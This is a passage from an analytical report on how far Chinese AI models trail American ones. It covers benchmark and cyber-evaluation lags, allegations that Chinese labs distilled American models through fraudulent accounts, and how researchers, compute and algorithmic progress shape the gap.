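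CAISI and Epoch AI have disagreed before. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek-V3.1. Epoch AI scored K2 Thinking at 145.1 and V3.1 at 138.5. The two organisations may have run V3.1 with different settings, but a discrepancy this large is a reason not to read much into a change of a month or two.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

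In July 2026 several commentators said that Chinese AI models had caught up with American ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based this claim on rankings by Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, building what users see on a web page, and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

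In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested cybersecurity, very long texts or serious mathematics. The results support a narrower claim than the headlines made, that K3 was near the frontier in coding.

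Scaling01 then measured K3's lag on two indexes. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. On an unofficial ECI calculation, K3 scored 155.5 and was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Each range runs from the time since an American lab released a slightly better model to the time since one released a slightly worse model.

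The ECI estimate fits the rest of the evidence better. In early results from Epoch AI, K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's unofficial ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. So K3 was a good model that arrived roughly on schedule, and the claim that it erased the American lead was wrong, at least for general capability.

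All these lags are backward-looking, measuring how long ago an American lab had a model only as good as the Chinese one. Policymakers often care more about when a Chinese lab will match today's best American model. Scaling01 estimated this for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave to only a limited group of users. If past trends hold, it estimated, a Chinese model will match Mythos around March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of about nine to 14. That is twice K3's backward-looking lag because Mythos was such a big jump. The estimate deserves less confidence than K3's lag because it is a forecast from a fitted line and uses a converted score for Mythos.

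In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese. Converting the 3% gap into months would require knowing how fast scores on the test are rising, and a small difference near the top of a scale can take a long time to close.

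### Cybersecurity

Both governments have examined cyber capability more closely than most other skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technical novice to expert level. It also had the models attack simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

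On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

That summary somewhat overstates V4-Pro's ability. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best cyber model even then. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long task.

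UK AISI and CAISI then tested K3 together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that measure how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

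On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, but the network has no defenders and was built with a route through it.

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months. K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so it is uncertain. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison shows what the labs can build, not what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Still, K3 led in web design but was far behind in exploiting software, which makes it unlikely that it had caught up in every area.

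### The position at the end of 2026

Estimates of the lag from November and December 2026 range from about three months to about six and a half. The lowest comes from Sebastian Raschka, whose results appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) ("Open-source AI led by Chinese companies: how does it compare with proprietary AI?"). He tracks how long open-weight models take to match closed ones on a fixed early version of Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when K3.1 Pro was released. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Fable 5.2 had by then reached 368 on the index, against 337 for K3.1 Pro.

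80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) gives the higher estimate, putting the best Chinese models level with American models from six and a half months earlier across dozens of tests. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, also wrote that evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models to be months behind. She thinks talk of catching up persists partly because people confuse frontier capability with other things, such as electricity supply and the popularity of open models.

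In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. The predicted gap would be near the upper end of what AISI measured for cyber skills in 2025 and well within Epoch AI's historical range, so it would not be unprecedented.

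### What distorts the measurements

Labs can train their models for specific benchmarks, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes as standard practice in much of the industry. It says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. If all labs do this equally, the measured lag should not change much. But a lab that is behind has more reason to focus on public benchmarks, and V4-Pro's poor results on the two unpublished sets in CAISI's evaluation suggest that its public scores overstate its ability, which makes the measured lag too short. The poor results don't prove deliberate tuning, since V4-Pro may just be weaker at those kinds of tasks.

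American labs also hold finished models for longer before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* thought that Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and that the real gap was about six months once this was taken into account. Nobody outside the companies can check such guesses. Scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add a month to the true gap. These delays matter more for comparing what the labs can do internally than for comparing what customers can buy.

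Even a public release can have several dates. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. If Epoch AI counted from the preview, the gap on 1 December 2025 would be more than 11 months instead of seven and a half, although the released model was not identical to the previewed one. Raschka counts from the day a lab publishes a model's weights. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so the 95-day lag he found for K3 would be 84 days if he counted from the launch.

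Evaluators may also fail to bring out an unfamiliar model's full abilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its evaluation set-up to them, which would make its measured lag too long.

None of these lags accounts for cost or model size. AISI found that on short cyber tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A lab may sell at a loss to win customers, but a 45-fold difference suggests that V4-Pro is much cheaper to run. Ignoring size may make K3 look better than it is. Scaling01 infers from a remark by the chief executive of Cursor, a company that makes coding software, that Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion parameters, about half as many as K3. If so, Moonshot needed a much larger model to beat Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks.

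### What a lag reveals about absorptive capacity

Capability lag by itself is a poor measure of absorptive capacity. A very skilled lab with few chips and a mediocre one with many could both be six months behind. Distillation could shorten a lab's lag even if the lab understands little of what it copies, and a chip shortage could lengthen the lag without making its researchers less able. If the gap widens to nine months, that will not show that Chinese researchers have become worse at using outside ideas.

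A stable lag rules out the simplest version of the friction argument, that the recipient can hardly use what it obtains. The frontier keeps moving, so a lab that stays six months behind has to improve as fast as the leaders do. By scaling01's fitted trends, Moonshot gained 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. Anthropic gained more, at 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview. The Chinese labs' rate of improvement could come from their own skill, distillation or computing power.

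Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1's capability lag at 130 days, the same as its technique lag, which makes sense because DeepSeek did not need a new pre-training run. This is only one case, and R1 would look further behind on a broader test of knowledge. But the equal lags suggest that when Chinese labs take much longer to match a model than to reproduce its methods, much of the extra time goes on chips and training runs.

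## How much of the catching up comes from distillation

Distillation is a simpler explanation for the Chinese labs' progress than skill. By training on the answers of American models, a lab could copy what those models do without learning how anyone built them. It would improve whenever an American lab released something better, but stay some months behind because it has to wait for the release, collect answers and train on them. The measured lags between Chinese and American models fit this pattern fairly well.

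### Learning from answers alone

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the word distillation in 2015 for something narrower. When labs apply their method to language models, a "teacher" model shows a "student" the probability it gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 1%, so the student learns the right answer and also which mistakes are reasonable. For each token, training tries to minimise

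−Σ p(x) × log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Customers of American labs get text, not the full list of probabilities. Each token in the text is one draw from that list, so the student can only minimise −log q(x) for the token the teacher produced. Averaged over very many draws, this is equivalent to training on the full list, because each token appears in proportion to its probability, but any single text carries much less information. Training on text does work even if the two models divide words into tokens differently, and the student's lab can discard wrong answers, so the student may train on better work than the teacher's average.

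Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on another model's text, but the name has stuck. The Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four ways labs can use a rival model's outputs: generating new examples, collecting chains of reasoning, cleaning other training data, and grading the student model's work. Grading is the least like copying, because the student model writes its own answers and the American model only scores them. The lab still has to run the reinforcement learning itself.

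### The accusations

In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes the memo and adds that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024.

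The same month brought a more detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three labs:

| Lab | Exchanges | What the requests were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, harmless-sounding replies to politically sensitive questions |
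| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, but three competing companies reported similar activity. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, but didn't name who was behind it.

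The White House followed on 23 April with a memo accusing mainly Chinese entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems", as quoted by Lawfare. The memo conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

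The alleged volumes then grew quickly. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Alibaba's alleged volume alone exceeded the combined total for the three labs in the February report. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

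The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese start-up. They wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategies, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

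The agencies also said Moonshot had used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable for K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. They said Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

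The claim about K3 is more limited than it sounds. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only in the last few weeks of post-training, long after it had settled the architecture and probably after most of the pre-training. Those answers might still have improved K3's coding a good deal.

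The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. Adding the purchase price of that data would hardly change the total. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output in 2024, so a billion tokens cost $15,000. The omission is significant only if the data's cost includes part of what the American labs spent developing the models that generated it.

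Showing that distillation is the "core" of the labs' strategy would require an estimate of how good the models would have been without distillation, which a count of tokens or exchanges can't provide.

### The replies

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own scientific work (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). In July, Moonshot had told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Those changes are real, but they do not rule out distilled training data.

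DeepSeek gave a more specific answer in September 2025, in material accompanying the Nature version of its R1 paper. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to pre-train V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of pre-training. The American agencies, by contrast, allege organised campaigns to train both V3 and R1.

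The technical evidence favours DeepSeek on the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, so there was little to copy, and R1-Zero learned without worked solutions. But V3-Base may still have picked up reasoning habits from text written by American models. DeepSeek may also have used American models for grading, which is one of the things Anthropic says it did with Claude.

American companies also train on one another's outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, distinguishes covert campaigns from legitimate distillation, which he considers vital to open AI development. That distinction matters for law and policy, but distillation's effect on the gap between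 the countries depends on whether it helps the Chinese labs more than their competitors. It probably does, since a lab at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

### What distillation did for Qwen's models

The cleanest public experiment is one that DeepSeek ran with its own model as the teacher. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller open models on them, without any further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares R1 with four of the students, all based on Qwen2.5:

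| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, which brought the same base model to only 47.0% on the AIME.

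The distillation also took very little computation. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the examples from R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 had been pre-trained on 18 trillion, so one pass through the examples takes about 1/2,800 as much computation as the pre-training. A lab that already has a good base model and gets access to a strong reasoning model can therefore catch up a long way in mathematics with little additional computation.

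But distillation looks best in mathematics. Epoch AI calculated that achieving the same improvement through pre-training alone would have taken several orders of magnitude more of it on MATH, but only several times as much on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand more knowledge. The distilled models also trailed R1 by more on GPQA than on MATH.

### How much compute it saves overall

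There is less evidence that distillation produces good results across many subjects, which a lab needs to match a frontier model. Epoch AI relies mainly on two cases. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from larger ones and, judging by their speed, seem to have several times fewer parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

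Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation could make a lab's compute go several times as far. It doubts that this would make up for the roughly tenfold compute disadvantage it thinks Chinese labs face. The several-fold estimate seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the evidence is poor. Savings in data and parameters don't convert directly into savings in compute, and neither case involved a lab distilling a rival's model without the rival's consent.

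Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax alone could have obtained 100 billion, and quotes Lambert's view that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

These totals depend heavily on the average length of an exchange. Lambert's range implies about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding sessions but high for ordinary questions. Writing about six companies and several American providers, the American agencies mentioned only "billions" of tokens.

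CNAS overstates the scale when it says that the tokens taken from Claude, even divided among the three labs, would exceed R1's set of examples by orders of magnitude. An equal third would be eight to 21 times as large, and the shares were far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, which at Lambert's rates is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's 6.4 billion. DeepSeek may well have taken more from OpenAI, or from Anthropic without being noticed. Still, DeepSeek has the strongest record of original engineering of the three labs and by far the smallest documented use of Claude.

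Measuring the effect properly would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing scores doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than in abstract puzzles, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did in CAISI's tests. This could be because coding skill is easier to extract from another model, or because Chinese labs care more about coding, which customers pay for.

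### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in a 2026 report on automated AI research that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months. It wrote that countering adversarial distillation could add roughly seven months to that lead. By those estimates, the lead would be about 15 months without distillation, which currently closes a little under half of it.

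Readers can't check either of the main inputs. IFP attributes the seven months to an unnamed "US industry estimate", and American AI companies have an interest in a high number. IFP attributes the tenfold compute advantage to forthcoming work. That advantage is also one country's over another, while what a lab can train depends on its own budget.

One can check whether 15 months is a sensible starting point. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of the leader's compute but equally good methods. It can match today's leading model once better methods and more chips have together raised its effective compute tenfold:

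wait in years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency × yearly growth in compute)

IFP writes elsewhere in the same report that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If the lab's compute also quadruples every year, the wait is log(10) ÷ log(40) = 0.62 years, or seven and a half months. That is about the lead IFP reports, so these growth rates would account for it without any distillation. If efficiency only triples and compute doubles each year, the wait is about 15 months, which is IFP's figure for a world without distillation.

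Distillation could account for anywhere from none to half of the catching up, depending on two growth rates that nobody knows well. The calculation is crude, and it wrongly assumes that the Chinese labs match American methods immediately. Distillation seems likely to save them a few months, given how well it works in the experiments. A saving of seven months is possible but near the top of what the public evidence can support.

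### Why distillation still takes skill

A model's answers contain almost no information about how its developers built it. DeepSeek could not have learned from conversations with Claude how to compress attention or train despite the slow connections between H800 chips, and Moonshot could not have learned how to stop attention scores from exploding when training with the Muon optimizer. Distillation can explain some of these models' knowledge and behavior, but not how the labs trained and ran such large models on limited hardware.

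How well distillation works also depends on the model being trained. DeepSeek trained all its Qwen students on R1's answers, yet their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6%. The more capable models got far more from the same material, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict, although here the difference lay in the model and not in the staff. IFP similarly argues that the smaller a Chinese model is compared with its American teacher, the less it can learn from it. A lab that wants to copy a frontier model therefore has to be able to pre-train a very large one.

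A student model that learns only from a teacher's text also sees few of the mistakes it will make itself, so it gets few examples of how to recover from them. This hardly matters in a short answer, but in a coding task with hundreds of steps, one odd early choice can take the model into a situation that none of the copied examples covered. Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the model practise the task itself. Epoch AI, following Lambert, concludes that labs with less compute will probably still need to do this training and build the simulated tasks and software it requires.

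Anthropic says Chinese labs used Claude to generate both answers to copy and tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. CNAS says China has few companies supplying the kind of expert-written data and training environments that American labs buy, and suggests that distillation may be making up for the shortage. If so, distillation replaces part of the data pipeline but not the rest of the training system.

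Distillation can take little skill when the goal is a narrow ability with checkable answers and someone else has already built the base model. In January 2025 a group led by Stanford researchers trained a ready-made Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. Its AIME score rose from about 27% to 50% after 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s. Choosing the questions took care, but a small academic team could do it.

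The leading Chinese labs have a much harder task, because they pre-train their own models and want them to be good at nearly everything. Even their accusers don't attribute all of their progress to copying. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the labs, accepts that how much a lab gains from distillation probably depends on how well it can fit the data into its own training. In a later paper on AI competition in 2028, Anthropic credits Chinese labs' talent alongside distillation and gaps in the export controls.

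### What happened when access became harder

If the labs depended on outputs from American models, cutting off the supply should slow them down. American companies improved their defences during 2026. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to the late-November Reuters article carried by The Business Times. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another person said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

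This is the closest thing to a direct test, and it suggests that distillation helped both labs, though it's hard to tell how much. Both accounts are anonymous, neither includes an estimate of how much delay the safeguards caused, and insiders may prefer to blame a late project on something external. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's existing 750-billion-parameter model, and a model that size could easily run late for ordinary engineering reasons.

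The chip shortage makes the effect of the safeguards even harder to judge, because an American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. Z.ai's November target had probably begun to slip before then, which is some evidence that the safeguards had an effect. But the longer delays in the Reuters report are mostly due to chips. Because of the new rule, Z.ai may miss the end of the year, and Moonshot expects that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing completely. The White House had already attributed K3's performance to both banned chips in Thailand and distilled data, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

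Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on the 750-billion-parameter model, and claimed that a new design made it as good as models three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm even part of that claim, Z.ai can still make progress through engineering when distillation becomes harder.

According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. This account undercuts any impression from Moonshot's July statement that it doesn't use distillation, though the statement was only about where K3's performance came from. It also means that Moonshot never really stopped getting answers from American models, so its slowdown shows at most the effect of switching teacher models.

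## The people, experiments and chips that absorption depends on

To use an outside technique, a lab needs researchers who understand it and enough computing power to test it and train a model with it. Export controls restrict computing power but do little about researchers, so their effect depends on whether Chinese labs are short of computing power or researchers. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot blamed safeguards against distillation for some of the labs' delays and warned that new American chip restrictions could cause more.

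### DeepSeek's researchers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers. OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, listed affiliations for 201 of them. Of those, 111 (55%) had listed only Chinese institutions. Another 49 had listed an American institution at some point, and 31 of these had spent just one year in the United States.

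These affiliations come from published work, so the true share who never left China could be above or below 55%. Someone who took a degree in California without publishing anything would count as never having left. But many Chinese researchers share a name in Latin letters, and a catalogue can easily merge two of them, which adds false foreign ties. The study places DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at a drug company, and it has DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which doesn't match published accounts of his career. The sample also includes people who do no research, such as the 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff among V3's authors.

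Johnston and Zegart repeated the analysis for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, adding the papers on V3.2 and V4. That brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions. The core of the team looks less domestic, since this was true of only ten of the 31 people credited on all seven papers.

The core team also numbered 31 in the first study. Anyone credited on all seven papers was credited on the first five, so the same 31 people have apparently stayed at DeepSeek through every major release. This matters because a company loses tacit knowledge when the people who hold it leave. Most of the institutions in the authors' records are universities and research institutes, so the study gives little reason to think that DeepSeek got its expertise from former employees of OpenAI or Anthropic.

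China seems to recruit most of its AI researchers at home and to win back few of those who leave. Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities train researchers who then go home, and in the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But a sample of people who write papers for a Chinese company will contain few who settled in America. Qian cites research that started instead with 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Prominent exceptions include Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who both returned from the United States.

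American labs also have more people and pay them more. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. Epoch AI found a smaller difference among junior researchers, who earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Those dollar figures use roughly the market exchange rate, which doesn't adjust for China's lower living costs. Qian adds that the chip shortage deters recruits, because researchers want to be able to try out their ideas.

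### What the labs already knew

DeepSeek inherited hardware and experience from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. Liang has said the fund had 100 graphics processors in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the most advanced AI chips available, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to Financial Times reporting cited by CSIS. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology groups, had as many. High-Flyer bought these chips before the first export controls.

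High-Flyer's trading experience may have helped DeepSeek as much as its chips did. High-frequency traders try to act on news a fraction of a second before their rivals, so they work hard to remove delays from their computers and networks. American AI labs told CSIS that they recruit engineers from such firms for this skill. DeepSeek's low-level work on the H800 required similar skills, which High-Flyer had been developing for years. Cohen and Levinthal would count that work at High-Flyer as research that built the company's absorptive capacity, even though it was done to trade shares.

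Chinese labs also learn from one another's publications, as DeepSeek did from Moonshot's version of Muon and Moonshot did from DeepSeek's latent attention. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a broader pattern by counting forks on GitHub, which are copies of shared code that a programmer can modify. Around major American policy announcements, language-model projects associated with China gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week each, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models and running them more cheaply.

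The increase in forks is large relative to the American increase, but it amounts to one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues show only that it coincided with the announcements. Open releases were also coming rapidly at the time and would have attracted programmers anyway. Open exchange clearly saves Chinese labs from repeating one another's work, but it does less to help them catch up, because American labs can read the same papers and code.

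### Why a known method still costs compute

A published method has worked in someone else's model, with that model's size, data and other components, so a lab has to test it in its own. Moonshot had to run trials to discover Muon's problem with attention scores, and DeepSeek had to run them to find a good setting for GRPO's clip. Engineers usually test a method in several small models, adjust it and test it again in a larger one before risking it in the final run.

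In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spend on this work. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, by dividing the number of operations used to train each released model by the speed at which H800 chips probably ran, then multiplying the chip hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

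| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |

The last column, which follows from the other figures, covers experiments, models that the companies never released, and the generation of training data. The percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute went into one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding its video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, though Denain and Wu consider that too low because the total still includes the cost of the video experiments.

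If copying were easy, companies behind the frontier could skip most experiments and spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to test it. The amounts are more informative than the percentages, since OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax on everything except final runs. A Chinese lab with a budget the size of Z.ai's or MiniMax's can test only a few of the ideas that OpenAI can, even if its researchers are equally good at choosing them.

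Some methods have also become more expensive. DeepSeek added reasoning to V3 with chip time worth $294,000, but labs now spend far more on this kind of training. Qian cites SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. A lab that learned today how either company trains its models might therefore be unable to afford the same training at full scale.

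### How a tenfold gap stays tenfold

Researchers often describe a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the number of times less computation it needs to match the old method's results. A gain of 2 makes a lab's chips as useful as twice as many chips running the old method. Whether this helps a lab catch up depends on who else gets the method. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10:

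| Situation | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| Both get a gain of 2 | 200 | 20 | 10 times |
| Only the follower gets a gain of 2 | 100 | 20 | 5 times |
| Both get a gain that grows with scale | 316 | 18 | 18 times |

The last row assumes that the gain equals the lab's compute raised to the power 0.25, which is 100^0.25 = 3.2 for the leader and 10^0.25 = 1.8 for the follower. Both labs are better off, but the leader's advantage grows.

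*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the field's progress has been like the last row. An earlier study had estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of this gain by training small models with and without the period's main inventions. Most inventions improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a model with all the inventions would be 21.7 times as efficient to train, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

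The large exception was the switch to the Transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models, from an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for an early form of the Transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds a 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. They conclude that better algorithms have helped companies with large computing budgets more than those with small budgets. They also warn that a method's benefits may appear only in large trials, so a lab with few chips may reject it.

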